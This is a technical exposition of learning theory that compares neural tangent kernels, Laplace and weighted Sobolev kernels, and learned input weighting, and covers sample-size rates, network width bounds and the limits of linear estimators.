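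Removing the biases from a network with one hidden layer can prevent it from representing whole families of functions. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the output of a bias-free ReLU network is a linear function plus an even one. The network cannot represent a nonlinear odd function such as x₁x₂x₃, however many neurons it has. In the kernel, the kinks at u = 1 and u = −1 cancel for odd degrees, and the eigenvalues for odd degrees from 3 upwards are zero. A second hidden layer or a bias removes the restriction. With an odd activation such as tanh, a bias-free network represents only odd functions at any depth.

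SELU is another ReLU variant with an exponential part. For a SELU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the even functions in the NTK space have smoothness order d/2 + 1/2 and the odd ones d/2 + 3/2. Holzmüller and Schölpple conjecture that in a network with several activations, the least smooth one determines the space.

### Depth and the Laplace kernel

For ReLU, every layer applies κ₁ to the result of the layer below. Near u = 1, κ₁(u) ≈ 1 − (1 − u) plus a term of order (1 − u)^(3/2), so a layer passes 1 − u on almost unchanged. No layer creates a fractional power lower than the one the NTK already has, so the exponent ν = ½ is the same at every depth. For the step function, the kernel κ₀ is close to 1 − (√2/π)(1 − u)^(1/2), so every layer takes a square root of 1 − u, up to a constant, and the exponent halves with each extra layer.

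Depth does change the constants. According to Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, the NTK of a bias-free ReLU network with L hidden layers is close to

(L + 1) − (L(L + 1)/(√2π)) · (1 − u)^(1/2)

for nearly identical inputs. For two inputs a distance r apart, this equals (L + 1)(1 − Lr/(2π)). Apart from the factor L + 1, the kernel therefore begins like a Laplace kernel with bandwidth 2π/L, which is 6.3 for one hidden layer and 0.63 for ten. The diameter of the sphere is 2. On the circle, *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) gives the eigenvalues as roughly D²/k² for depth D, so the space is H¹ at every depth, and depth only rescales the norm.

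Chen and Xu prove that the ReLU NTK with biases and the Laplace kernel have the same RKHS on the sphere. They expand both kernels in powers of u. Both have (1 − u)^(1/2) as their leading fractional power, so the coefficient of u^j falls like j^(−3/2) in the Laplace kernel and at least as fast in the NTK. Subtracting the NTK from a large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel therefore leaves only non-negative coefficients. Any function of u with such a power series is a kernel on spheres of every dimension, so the difference is a kernel, and every function in the NTK space also lies in the Laplace space. Amnon Geifman and colleagues had already proved the reverse inclusion. Vakili and colleagues extend the equivalence to powers of the ReLU, showing that the activation max(0, z)^s gives the space of the Matérn kernel of order s − ½.

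Bietti and Bach tested the effect of depth on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They ran kernel ridge regression on 50,000 images and chose ρ on another 10,000. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent.

| Hidden layers | MNIST, NTK | MNIST, NNGP | Fashion-MNIST, NTK | Fashion-MNIST, NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.49 | 98.60 | 90.65 | 90.75 |
| 2 | 98.53 | 98.67 | 90.62 | 90.87 |
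| 3 | 98.49 | 98.66 | 90.55 | 90.89 |
| 4 | 98.46 | 98.65 | 90.50 | 90.88 |

Depth makes almost no difference, and the Laplace kernel scores nearly as well, with 98.39 and 90.38. Bietti and Bach conclude that the kernel regime cannot explain the benefits of depth in fully connected networks. Their result does not cover convolutional networks, where depth may still help a fixed kernel.

Kernels with the same space can still differ, however. With one hidden layer and biases that start at zero, the ReLU NTK is (u + 1)κ₀(u) + κ₁(u), which is close to 3 − 2r/π for inputs a small distance r apart. The Laplace kernel 3e^(−2r/(3π)) has the same value and slope at r = 0. But for perpendicular inputs, the NTK is 0.82 and the Laplace kernel is 2.22. Such inputs are therefore mostly unrelated under the NTK but similar under the Laplace kernel, which affects predictions from a limited sample.

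### What the space H^1536 means for images

A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. After scaling to unit length, it lies on the sphere S^3071, so the ReLU NTK space is H^(3071/2+1/2) = H^1536. Its order, 1,536, is barely above 1,535.5, which a Sobolev space on this sphere must exceed to be an RKHS.

At individual points the condition is far weaker than 1,536 derivatives suggest. From the approximation 2 − r/π for the NTK, the reproducing property gives, for nearby inputs x and x′ a distance r apart,

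|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2r/π), approximately.

This is the same square-root law as for the kernel 1 + min(x, y) on a line, and it holds in every dimension. Bietti and Mairal show that functions of norm 1 in this space can be arbitrarily steep. The minimum-norm interpolant is a sum of functions K(·, xᵢ), each with a cone-shaped tip at the training input xᵢ, where the function has no gradient. A Sobolev norm averages over volume, and the neighbourhood of a single point has so little volume in 3,071 dimensions that such a tip adds very little to the norm.

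The order 1,536 therefore reflects the dimension more than the smoothness. If the images lay on a smooth surface of 35 dimensions, as Spigler, Geiger and Wyart estimated for CIFAR-10, the kernel's space on that surface would be H¹⁸. A target with 1.75 derivatives, which is also their estimate, would have a source exponent of about 0.1 on the surface, compared with 0.001 on the whole sphere.

As with other kernels on many inputs, the Sobolev order describes only the eigenvalues of very high degree. For a network with one hidden layer, biases and uniform inputs, the eigenvalues of the quadratic harmonics are about 4,200 times smaller than those of the linear ones. They would be 2^3072 times smaller if the law k^(−3072) held from degree 1. There are about 4.8 billion cubic harmonics, so no image dataset is large enough for the power law to matter under uniform inputs. What the kernel learns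 is determined by the eigenvalues of the first few degrees, which norm equivalence does not determine.

The space also does not contain the networks themselves. The output of a ReLU network with finitely many neurons has kinks along entire surfaces, so it lies in H^t only for t < 3/2. On spheres of dimension 2 or more, its NTK norm is infinite unless the kinks cancel. Bietti and Mairal point out that a finite network can be close to a function in the RKHS without sharing that function's smoothness guarantees.

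### The random function at the start

A network with standard random weights starts training from a random function f₀ rather than from zero. According to the solution formula, its error is the same as if gradient flow had started at zero and learned f⋆ − f₀, so a smooth target f⋆ does not help if f₀ is rough.

Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization*, work out the consequence for ReLU networks with inputs in a d-dimensional region. In the infinite-width limit, f₀ is a draw from the Gaussian process with the NNGP kernel. It lies in H^t for t < 3/2 and no further, whatever the dimension. Putting t = 3/2 into the rate n^(−2t/(2t+d)) gives

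n^(−3/(d+3)),

and Chen and colleagues prove that the excess risk cannot fall faster than this, even for a very smooth target. With ten inputs, halving the error takes about 20 times as much data. For a target in the NTK space and a start at zero, it takes about 3.8 times as much.

Most proofs avoid the problem by assuming a mirrored start. The trained model is the difference between two copies of the network that begin with identical weights, so its initial output is exactly zero. According to Chen and colleagues, either mirrored starts should improve practical networks, or the kernel regime does not fully explain why networks with standard starts perform so well.

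### How wide a network must be to match its kernel

The infinite-width limit leaves open how wide a real network has to be. Zhou and colleagues answer this for fully connected networks with L hidden layers of width m. The activation must have bounded values and two bounded derivatives, and the start must be mirrored. Let τ be the learning rate times the number of steps. The mean squared difference between the trained network and gradient descent with its infinite-width NTK is then at most

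C^L · d · τ⁴/m,

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs and C depends on the activation. The proof adds up three errors:

- **Linearisation.** The squared distance that the parameters travel is at most 4τ, and a bound on the second derivatives limits the error to order τ³/m.
- **Training.** The linearised network follows the gradients of the real one, which differ slightly from its own. This adds an error of order τ⁴/m.
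- **Random kernel.** The tangent kernel at the start differs from its infinite-width limit by about √(d/m). Over the course of training, this difference grows by a factor of at most τ², and squaring gives τ⁴d/m.

To reach the minimax rate n^(−r/(r+1/α)), kernel gradient descent has to stop at τ ≈ n^(1/(r+1/α)). The network matches it if the difference is no larger than that rate, which requires a width of about

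m ≈ C^L · d · n^((r+4)/(r+1/α)).

Zhou and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide deep networks trained by gradient descent attain the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, when r + 1/α > 1. The required width is polynomial in n. Previous near-optimal results for deep networks with smooth activations covered only linear combinations of many small networks.

The required width, though polynomial in n, is still very large. With r = 1, α = 2 and n = 10,000, training stops at τ ≈ 464, the target error is about 0.002 and the width is 10,000^(10/3), or about 2 × 10¹³ neurons per layer, before the factor C^L · d. The weight matrix between two such layers would have about 5 × 10²⁶ entries. For stochastic gradient descent, which uses one sample per step, the exponent rises from 10/3 to 4 and the width to 10¹⁶. For one hidden layer, Zhou and colleagues cite a requirement of only n^(2/3), or 464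 neurons, for the same r and α, but with a factor of d⁵.

These widths are sufficient but may be much larger than necessary. Zhou and colleagues trained networks of width 64 to 512 on a quadratic target with five inputs. As the width grew, the gap between network and kernel shrank consistently, and the network's test error approached the kernel's.

The theorem also excludes ReLU, which has a kink. It allows sigmoid, but gives no rate for a target with only finitely many derivatives, because the eigenvalues of the sigmoid NTK fall faster than any power and the target therefore has source exponent zero. The value α = 2 corresponds to inputs on a five-dimensional sphere and an activation whose third derivative is the first to jump. For ReLU, El Khoury and colleagues prove minimax rates, up to logarithmic factors, for early-stopped networks with one hidden layer whose width is polynomial in n.

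No network in use comes near 10¹³ neurons per layer, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the accuracy of real networks. It still shows that depth and a non-convex training problem do not prevent a network from doing as well as its kernel. The proof keeps the network close to the kernel solution, so it cannot show that a network does better than the kernel.

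## Norms weighted by inputs, directions and data density

The Laplace kernel and the tangent kernels of fully connected networks treat all input directions alike. If only a few of 100 inputs affect the target, the norms of these kernels still allow as much variation along the irrelevant inputs as along the relevant ones, and the method uses most of its samples to rule out that variation. A weighted norm penalises variation more in some inputs, groups of inputs, directions or regions than in others. Such weights can lower the constant in an error bound or improve the rate. The data distribution also acts as a weighting, because kernel eigenvalues depend on how widely the inputs spread in each direction.

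### One component for each group of inputs

Suppose the d inputs are independent. The ANOVA decomposition (short for "analysis of variance") writes f as a sum of components, one for each group u of inputs:

f(x) = ∑ᵤ fᵤ(xᵤ).

The component for the empty group is the mean of f. The component for input j alone is the average of f over all other inputs, minus the mean. For a pair, we average over the remaining inputs and subtract the mean and the two single-input components, and so on up to the full group. The components are orthogonal, so their variances add up to the variance of f. For f = x₁x₂ with inputs uniform on [0, 1], the single-input components are ½(x₁ − ½) and ½(x₂ − ½), and the pair component is (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½). The two single-input components account for 6/7 of the variance.

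Some functions of many inputs are nearly additive. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (Owen, 2026) describes a 360-input financial valuation problem in which the single-input components account for about 99.96% of the variance. In a harder problem of the same kind, they account for about 94%.

A weighted norm charges each component separately. For inputs on [0, 1] a common choice is

‖f‖² = ∑ᵤ (1/γᵤ) ∫ (∂ᵘfᵤ)² dxᵤ,

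where ∂ᵘ differentiates once along each input in u and γᵤ > 0 is the weight of the group. A small γᵤ makes any variation that involves the group u expensive. For x₁x₂ the squared norm is 1/16 + 1/(4γ₁) + 1/(4γ₂) + 1/γ₁₂, if the empty group has weight 1.

There are 2^d groups, so nobody sets the weights one by one. Ian Sloan and Henryk Woźniakowski proposed product weights in 1998. Each input j gets one number γⱼ, and the weight of a group is the product of the numbers of its members. With γⱼ = j^(−2), the pair of inputs 3 and 5 has weight 1/225. Gnewuch, Kritzer and Ritter (2026), in *Embeddings of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces with General Weights*, note that product weights are exactly the case in which the kernel factorises:

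K(x, y) = ∏ⱼ (1 + γⱼ k(xⱼ, yⱼ)).

The kernel k is for mean-zero functions f of one input, with squared norm ∫f′². Some applications, such as differential equations with random coefficients, need weights that also depend on the size of the group.

This norm involves at most one derivative in each input, but it includes mixed derivatives, up to the one along all d inputs. The function |x₁ − ½| has a finite norm, but |x₁ − x₂| does not because its mixed derivative is concentrated on the diagonal. The norm therefore favours structure along the coordinate axes.

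### When the number of inputs stops mattering

Sloan and Woźniakowski studied integration, where the task is to estimate the average of f over the cube from n of its values. The kernel k has eigenfunctions √2 cos(πmx) with eigenvalues 1/(π²m²), which sum to 1/6, so the eigenvalues of K add up to

E[K(X, X)] = ∏ⱼ (1 + γⱼ/6) ≤ exp(∑ⱼ γⱼ/6).

For n random points, the squared error for the worst function of norm 1 is on average (E[K(X, X)] − 1)/n. With 100 inputs and every γⱼ = 1, the numerator is about 5 million. With γⱼ = j^(−2), it is at most about 0.30 for any number of inputs. The numerator stays bounded as inputs are added if and only if ∑ⱼ γⱼ is finite. Owen reports that a stronger condition, a finite sum of √γⱼ, allows well-chosen points to reach an error close to 1/n.

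The same condition works for regression. For targets in an RKHS, the n^(−1/2) guarantee bounds the excess risk by a constant multiple of Rσ·√(E[K(X, X)]/n), where R bounds the norm of the target. Neither R nor E[K(X, X)] depends on d if the weights have a finite sum and the target's norm stays bounded as d grows.

Recovering a function from noiseless samples to within a given maximum error requires a slightly stronger condition on the weights γⱼ. Weimar (2013), in *Several Approaches to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, shows for one weighted Sobolev space that a sample size independent of d suffices exactly when ∑ⱼ γⱼ^κ stays bounded for some κ below 1. Weimar also proves that, for a class of infinitely differentiable functions with weighted derivatives, the curse of dimensionality disappears exactly when the average of γⱼ^κ over the d inputs tends to zero for some κ below 1.

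These are strong assumptions about the target. With γⱼ = j^(−2), the largest ball in this space whose functions all have variance at most 1 has radius π. Within that ball, the eigenvalues above limit the variance from input 10 on its own to 0.01, and the total variance from all interactions among three or more inputs to 1/(36π⁴), about 0.0003. A function outside these limits can still belong to the space, but its norm is large. In Owen's example, the product of (xⱼ − ½) over the first r inputs has norm r!, which is 120 for r = 5 and about 3.6 million for r = 10.

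### Different numbers of derivatives along different inputs

Group weights leave the number of derivatives the same for every input. If the target is smoother along some inputs than along others, the rate itself changes. Take periodic functions and let sᵢ be the number of derivatives along input i, with the squared norm

∑ₖ (1 + ∑ᵢ |kᵢ|^(2sᵢ)) |cₖ|².

Suppose a method keeps the Fourier modes whose weight is at most Λ². Along input i this allows frequencies up to about Λ^(1/sᵢ), so the number of modes is about Λ^S, where S = ∑ᵢ 1/sᵢ. The squared bias is at most of order Λ^(−2) and the variance is of order Λ^S/n. Balancing them gives the error rate

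n^(−2/(2+S)).

If every sᵢ equals t, then S = d/t and we recover the rate n^(−2t/(2t+d)). The function is infinitely smooth in any irrelevant input, so that input adds nothing to S.

For example, suppose a function of ten inputs has two derivatives in each input. Then S = 5, and an error of 0.01 needs 10 million samples if all constants are 1. If the function has 16 derivatives in eight of the inputs instead, S falls to 1.5 and about 3,200 samples are enough. The space is an RKHS when S < 2, so this second space is an RKHS with only two derivatives in its roughest inputs. An ordinary Sobolev space with ten inputs needs more than five derivatives to be an RKHS.

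A kernel that treats all directions alike cannot exploit differences in smoothness between inputs. To learn a wave of frequency m along one of the rough inputs, it must also admit every other wave of frequency up to m, and there are about m^10 of those. Its error therefore falls at the rate for the least smooth input, however smooth the others are.

### Regions and densities as weights

A norm can also charge different prices in different places. On the interval from 0 to 1, take

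‖f‖² = f(0)² + ∫₀¹ w(x) f′(x)² dx

for some positive function w. The reproducing property gives the kernel

K(x, y) = 1 + ∫₀^min(x,y) dt/w(t),

which is the kernel 1 + min(x, y) on an axis that stretches where w is small. The ramp of slope 100 and length 0.01, whose squared norm was 100, costs only 1 if w = 0.01 along it. The user has to know where the ramp is, however, and a small w in the wrong place only admits more noise.

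On unbounded domains the natural choice for w is the density of the inputs. The plain Sobolev norm on the whole line excludes f(x) = x and even the constants, because their squares have infinite integrals. For a standard normal input with density p, the norm

‖f‖² = ∫ (f² + f′²) p dx

gives f(x) = x a squared norm of 2. Its eigenfunctions are the Hermite polynomials, and with cⱼ the coefficient of the polynomial of degree j, the squared norm is ∑ⱼ (1 + j)cⱼ². The eigenvalues are therefore 1/(1 + j), compared with a decay of j^(−2) for the first-order norm on an interval.

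The slower decay has a simple cause. A Hermite polynomial of degree j oscillates with a frequency of about √j over an interval whose length is also proportional to √j. Limiting the frequency to F thus leaves about F² functions instead of F. With d normal inputs it leaves about F^(2d), and a target with t derivatives in this norm has the rate

n^(−2t/(2t+2d)),

as if there were twice as many inputs. This is the cost of letting the target grow and oscillate in the tails, where few samples fall. The first-order kernel is also unbounded, and the sum of its eigenvalues diverges, so theorems that assume a bounded kernel do not cover it.

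### Low-dimensional data and unequal variances

Even with an unweighted kernel, the input distribution acts as a weight. In the extreme case, the data lie on a smooth surface of intrinsic dimension d₀ inside the d-dimensional space. A Matérn kernel behaves on such a surface like its d₀-dimensional counterpart, as the Laplace kernel does on a line segment. A target with t derivatives along the surface therefore has the rate n^(−2t/(2t+d₀)) regardless of d, provided t is not so large that ridge regression saturates. Cross-validation can choose ρ as usual, so the user doesn't need to know the surface.

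Real data rarely lie exactly on a surface, but they often vary much more in some directions than in others. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, study a simple model of this. The inputs have d₀ signal directions with variance r² and d − d₀ noise directions with variance 1, and the target depends only on the signal directions. In their theorem for kernel ridge regression with a rotation-invariant kernel, the number

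D = max(d₀, d/r²)

takes the place of the input dimension. Learning the part of the target of degree ℓ takes about D^ℓ samples instead of d^ℓ.

This follows from the eigenvalue formula based on the data covariance. When the inputs are rescaled to a total variance of 1, each signal direction has variance r²/(r²d₀ + d − d₀), which is about 1/(d₀ + d/r²). This is within a factor of 2 of 1/D, so a polynomial of degree ℓ in the signal directions has an eigenvalue of order D^(−ℓ). The table uses d = 1,000 and d₀ = 10.

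| Signal variance r² | D | Samples for the quadratic part, D² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

The theorem holds in the limit of large dimension, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Raising the signal variance above d/d₀ brings no further gain. If the target depends on a noise direction instead, unequal variances hurt learning. At r² = 1,000, a noise direction has an eigenvalue about 11 times smaller than it would have with equal variances. Dividing each column of a table by its standard deviation removes this weighting along the coordinates, which helps only if the original variances were misleading.

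Ghorbani and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels in ten classes. Most of the variance in images is in low spatial frequencies, and the labels presumably depend mainly on those too. They added noise to the high frequencies of both the training and the test images, which evens out the variances. On the original images, a network with one hidden layer and several kernel methods had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the accuracy of the kernel methods fell rapidly, while the network's fell much less. The kernels' weights therefore depended on the distribution of the data, and the network could learn better ones in training.

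### Choosing the weights by the smallest norm

When nobody knows which inputs matter, a method has to learn the weights from the samples. Darges and Weidensager do this for noise-free data with what they call total sensitivity kernels. Each input k has a kernel κₖ with κₖ(x, x) = 1 and a factor Σₖ between 0 and 1, and the full kernel is

K(x, y) = ∏ₖ (1 − Σₖ + Σₖ κₖ(xₖ, yₖ)).

Multiplying out gives a sum over groups, in which the group u has the weight

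γᵤ = ∏_{k in u} Σₖ · ∏_{k not in u} (1 − Σₖ).

The weights add up to 1, so increasing one reduces the total of the others. The weight γᵤ is the probability of obtaining the group u if each input k is included independently with probability Σₖ. The components of this kernel need not be orthogonal under the input distribution, unlike those of the ANOVA decomposition.

Suppose a target on ten inputs depends only on input 1. If every Σₖ is ½, the group {1} has weight 2^(−10), so the target's squared norm is 1,024 times its squared norm as a function of input 1 alone. If Σ₁ = 0.9 and the other Σₖ are 0.01, the weight is 0.9 · 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.82, and the factor falls to about 1.2.

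These numbers hold when the constant functions lie outside each one-input space, as they do for the Gaussian kernel. The space of the Laplace kernel with bandwidth 1 on the interval [0, 1] contains the constants. An inactive input with Σₖ = ½ then contributes a factor of 6/5 instead of 2, so the 1,024 shrinks to about 10.

Darges and Weidensager convert the norm into a sample size using a guarantee of the same n^(−1/2) type, with an excess risk of order ‖f‖/√n. For a fixed error, n must grow in proportion to ‖f‖². If the one-input norm and all other constants are 1, an error of 0.01 takes about 10 million samples with equal factors of ½ and about 12,000 with the adapted ones, a ratio of 842. The bound does not depend on how fast the eigenvalues fall. For a kernel with capacity exponent α, the minimax formula at r = 1 instead gives a ratio of 842^(1/α), which is 29 for α = 2.

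Darges and Weidensager choose the factors that minimise ‖f‖². As a function of one factor, with the others fixed and constants outside the one-input spaces, the squared norm is

A/Σₖ + B/(1 − Σₖ),

where A collects the components that involve input k and B those that do not. The minimum is at Σₖ = √A/(√A + √B). If A is nine times B, for example, Σₖ is 0.75. Considered jointly, the squared norm is a sum of terms βᵤ/θᵤ, in which βᵤ ≥ 0 depends only on the target and θᵤ is a product of factors such as Σₖ and 1 − Σₖ. Each term is a convex function of the factors, and Darges and Weidensager prove that their sum is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. It therefore has at most one minimum and no false ones.

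The true norm is unknown, so the method minimises yᵀG⁻¹y, the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant. It never decreases as samples are added, because each new sample leaves fewer interpolants to choose from, and it never exceeds ‖f‖². Darges and Weidensager show that it converges to ‖f‖² uniformly over all factors between η and 1 − η, for any fixed η > 0. If the largest gap between the two over this range is ε and the curvature is at least m, the learned factors lie within 2√(ε/m) of the best ones.

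The best factor for an irrelevant input is exactly 0, which is outside the theorem's range. Restricting all factors to between 0.01 and 0.99 avoids this problem, and the norm of the target in the example would then be only about 1.1 times its one-input norm. Whether the finite-sample objective is convex is still open, although every second-derivative matrix that Darges and Weidensager computed at random factors was positive definite.

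They compared the method on six targets with the plain product of the κₖ, the unweighted kernel ∏(1 + κₖ), and a Gaussian kernel with one learned length scale per input. The entries are root-mean-square errors on 10,000 new points. They are comparable only within a row, because the scale differs between rows.

| Target | Inputs | Learned factors | Plain product | Unweighted groups | Length scales |
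|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, all inputs important | 8 | 0.565 | 0.671 | 0.507 | – |
| Product, unequal inputs | 8 | 0.096 | 0.233 | 0.139 | – |
| Product, few important inputs | 8 | 0.026 | 0.128 | 0.060 | – |
| Formula with single inputs and pairs | 100 | 0.480 | 108 | 71.7 | 0.479 |
| Diffusion equation | 62 | 0.0020 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.0003 |
| Modified Griewank function | 40 | 1.18 | 29.3 | 24.6 | 11.9 |

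With many inputs, the learned factors reduced the error of the plain product kernel by factors of about 226, 69 and 25. Part of this gap comes from a weak baseline. A product of 62 Gaussian kernels is almost zero for any two distinct points, so the plain kernel predicts the diffusion target no better than a constant would. Length scales did about seven times better than the factors on the diffusion problem and ten times worse on the Griewank function, which mixes interactions of many orders. When all eight inputs were important, the unweighted kernel was best.

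Using one factor per input also limits which structures the kernel can favour. Suppose the target is the sum of a function of inputs 1 and 2 and a function of inputs 3 and 4, each with squared norm 1 and no single-input parts. By symmetry, the best factors are all ½, which gives every group of inputs weight 1/16 and the target a squared norm of 32. If the group weights could be chosen freely with the same total, putting ½ on each of the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} would give a squared norm of 4. The theory also assumes independent inputs and, more importantly, labels without noise.

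### Learning weights from noisy data

The smallest-norm rule fails when labels are noisy. Interpolating noisy labels adds σ² times the trace of G⁻¹ to the expected value of yᵀG⁻¹y. G has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues average 1 and the trace of its inverse is at least n, with equality only when G is the identity. Among the kernels of Darges and Weidensager, G is closest to the identity when all factors are near 1. The target contributes at most ‖f‖², so as the sample grows, the noise term dominates and the rule marks every input as important.

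Gaussian process regression avoids this by another criterion. Automatic relevance determination uses the kernel exp(−½∑ₖ(xₖ − yₖ)²/ℓₖ²), where each length scale ℓₖ is a relevance parameter, and chooses the length scales and the noise variance to minimise

yᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y + log det(G + σ²I).

The first term favours a good fit with a small norm, where σ² accounts for the noise. The second term penalises kernels flexible enough to fit any data, since the determinant is largest when G is the identity. A long length scale makes the kernel nearly constant along the corresponding input.

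Follain and Bach (2025), in *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation*, learn directions as well as inputs. They fit functions of the form

f(x) = c + (1/m) ∑ⱼ gⱼ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩),

where each gⱼ is a function of one variable with gⱼ(0) = 0 and squared norm ∫gⱼ′². For fixed directions wⱼ this is kernel ridge regression, with a kernel that averages min(|a|, |b|) over the projections a = ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ and b = ⟨wⱼ, x′⟩ and counts zero when a and b have opposite signs. The method alternates between solving the ridge problem exactly and moving the directions one gradient step. It also penalises the size of the wⱼ, because longer directions would otherwise always make the fit cheaper. One version of the penalty pushes the weights of entire inputs to exactly zero, and another pushes the wⱼ into a space of few dimensions.

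For inputs of bounded length, Follain and Bach bound the excess risk by a multiple of the target's norm times

min(√(d/n), n^(−1/6)),

up to logarithmic factors. If the target depends on only a few directions, its norm is no larger than that of the corresponding function of a few variables, so the bound has no exponential dependence on d. The theorem covers only the simplest penalty, which worked less well in their experiments than the penalties designed to select inputs or directions. It also assumes that the algorithm finds the global minimum, and it does not guarantee that the method finds the right directions.

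In simulations with three relevant directions among 15 inputs, the method recovered these directions with a few hundred samples, whereas a ReLU network with 50 neurons did not, even where it predicted well. On real tabular datasets with 400 training rows, the version that seeks few directions did about as well as the network, and ridge regression with a fixed kernel was often the worst. In a test with 214 samples, 45 inputs and five relevant directions, replacing the method's one-variable kernel with an exponential or Gaussian kernel gave an equally good fit to the training data but much larger test errors. Follain and Bach attribute this to local minima, but it could equally be ordinary overfitting.

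Recursive feature machines, which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Parthe Pandit and Mikhail Belkin introduced in 2022, learn directions without any gradient descent on the weights. They start with a standard kernel such as the Laplace kernel, fit f by kernel regression, and compute the average gradient outer product

M = (1/n) ∑ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The next round replaces the squared distance ‖x − x′‖² in the kernel with (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′) and fits again. A few rounds are usually enough. For example, if f(x) = x₁ + x₂, the entries of M in the 2×2 block for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and the rest are 0. The new squared distance is the square of (x₁ − x₁′) + (x₂ − x₂′), so the kernel no longer depends on x₁ − x₂ or on the other inputs.

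### What learned weights cost, and when they pick the wrong inputs

Selecting a few inputs takes few samples but can take a great deal of computation. Choosing the best of L fits on n′ held-out pairs adds an error of order (log L)/n′. There are about 166 million ways to choose three inputs out of 1,000, and the logarithm of that number is only 19, so 1,000 held-out pairs keep the added error near 0.02. But fitting 166 million kernels is infeasible. Gradient-based methods use only a few dozen or a few hundred fits, each taking on the order of n³ operations without approximations, but they are not guaranteed to find the best choice.

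Factors that favour the wrong input can increase the norm as much as equal factors do. With Σ₁ = 0.9 and factors of 0.01 for the other nine inputs, the squared norm of a function of input 2 alone is 1,084 times its one-input squared norm, slightly more than the 1,024 times given by equal factors of ½.

Pure interactions are the hardest case for methods that start from an unweighted fit. Suppose the target is x₁x₂, with d = 1,000 inputs and n = 1,000 samples. A rotation-invariant kernel learns about 1/(1 + d²/n) of a quadratic target, which is 0.1% here. The gradients of the first fit then reflect mostly sampling error, so a recursive feature machine can build its next kernel around the wrong inputs. A target that also contains x₁ and x₂ as linear terms is much easier, because learning those terms takes only about d samples and their gradients identify both inputs.

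When inputs are strongly correlated, the learned weights don't show which one the target depends on. If x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁, a function of either one fits the samples almost equally well, and small differences in the noise decide which gets the weight. Predictions remain accurate as long as new inputs have the same correlation.

Relevance parameters can also mislead when the model fits well. A length scale measures how quickly the function bends along an input, so an input with a strong but linear effect gets a long length scale, just as a nearly irrelevant one does. Dropping the inputs with the longest length scales may therefore remove one that explains much of the variance.

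## Functions that networks learn with fewer samples than fixed kernels

Weighting inputs or directions helps a kernel method when the weights suit the target. But with a fixed kernel, the fitted function depends linearly on the labels, which limits how well it can learn a target with isolated jumps or kinks. Networks that learn features do not have this limit, and for some classes of targets they need far fewer samples than any fixed kernel. For smooth targets that vary in all directions, they can need more samples than a fixed kernel.

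### Predictions that are linear in the labels

Kernel ridge regression predicts f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(G + nρI)⁻¹y. The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the labels y, and the weights depend on the kernel, ρ and the inputs but not on the target. Statisticians call such a method a linear estimator. Kernel gradient flow with a fixed stopping time is also a linear estimator, and so is a very wide network in the kernel regime, apart from its random initial function.

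Suppose a target is nearly flat on one half of an interval and oscillates on the other. A good method would average many neighbouring labels on the flat half, to reduce the noise, and few on the oscillating half. A linear estimator's weights do not depend on the labels, so it can do this only if the flat half is known in advance. Cross-validation uses the labels to choose ρ, but ρ is a single number for the whole input space.

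A square wave shows how much accuracy this costs. Let the target be the square wave with values 1 and −1, shifted by an unknown distance, so that |cₖ| = 2/(π|k|) for odd k whatever the shift. To simplify the calculation, suppose that noise adds an independent error of variance σ²/n to each coefficient. Cai (2012), in *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation*, describes how this model corresponds to regression on evenly spaced inputs. Averaged over all shifts, the error of a linear estimator depends on the target only through |cₖ|². The best choice multiplies the k-th coefficient by |cₖ|²/(|cₖ|² + σ²/n), and its average error is

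∑ₖ |cₖ|² (σ²/n)/(|cₖ|² + σ²/n) ≈ σ/√n.

The best linear estimator has the same average error on the square wave as on its random-phase version, which is rough over the whole interval. It therefore does not benefit from the square wave being constant except at two points.

A nonlinear method can try every possible shift and keep the one with the smallest training error. If a candidate jump is a distance δ from the true one, about nδ predictions are off by 2. This raises the sum of squared errors by 4nδ on average, while the noise changes it by about 4σ√(nδ). The two are equal at δ = σ²/n, so the excess risk is of order σ²/n. With σ = 1 and 10,000 samples, the best linear estimator has an error of 0.01, and the search has an error below 0.001.

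### Besov spaces and wavelets

The search works only because the user knows the shape of the target. Besov spaces describe much larger classes of functions that may be rough in a few places. They extend the shift comparison behind fractional Sobolev norms from squares to p-th powers. For an order α between 0 and 1, the simplest version requires

(∫ |f(x + t) − f(x)|^p dx)^(1/p) ≤ C·t^α

for every shift t > 0, and higher orders use repeated differences. At a jump of height 2, the difference is nonzero only over a length t, so the left side is 2t^(1/p). A jump therefore has order ½ when p = 2 and order 1 when p = 1. A smaller p gives less weight to rare large changes.

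For functions of one variable, the minimax rate over a Besov class of order α is n^(−2α/(2α+1)). When p < 2, linear estimators reach only n^(−2s/(2s+1)), where s = α + ½ − 1/p. For functions with jumps (α = 1, p = 1), the linear rate is n^(−1/2) and the minimax rate is n^(−2/3). For functions with kinks (α = 2, p = 1), the linear rate is n^(−3/4) and the minimax rate is n^(−4/5). Donoho and Johnstone (1998), in *Minimax estimation via wavelet shrinkage*, proved that no linear estimator reaches the minimax rate when p < 2, and that a simple nonlinear method comes close to it.

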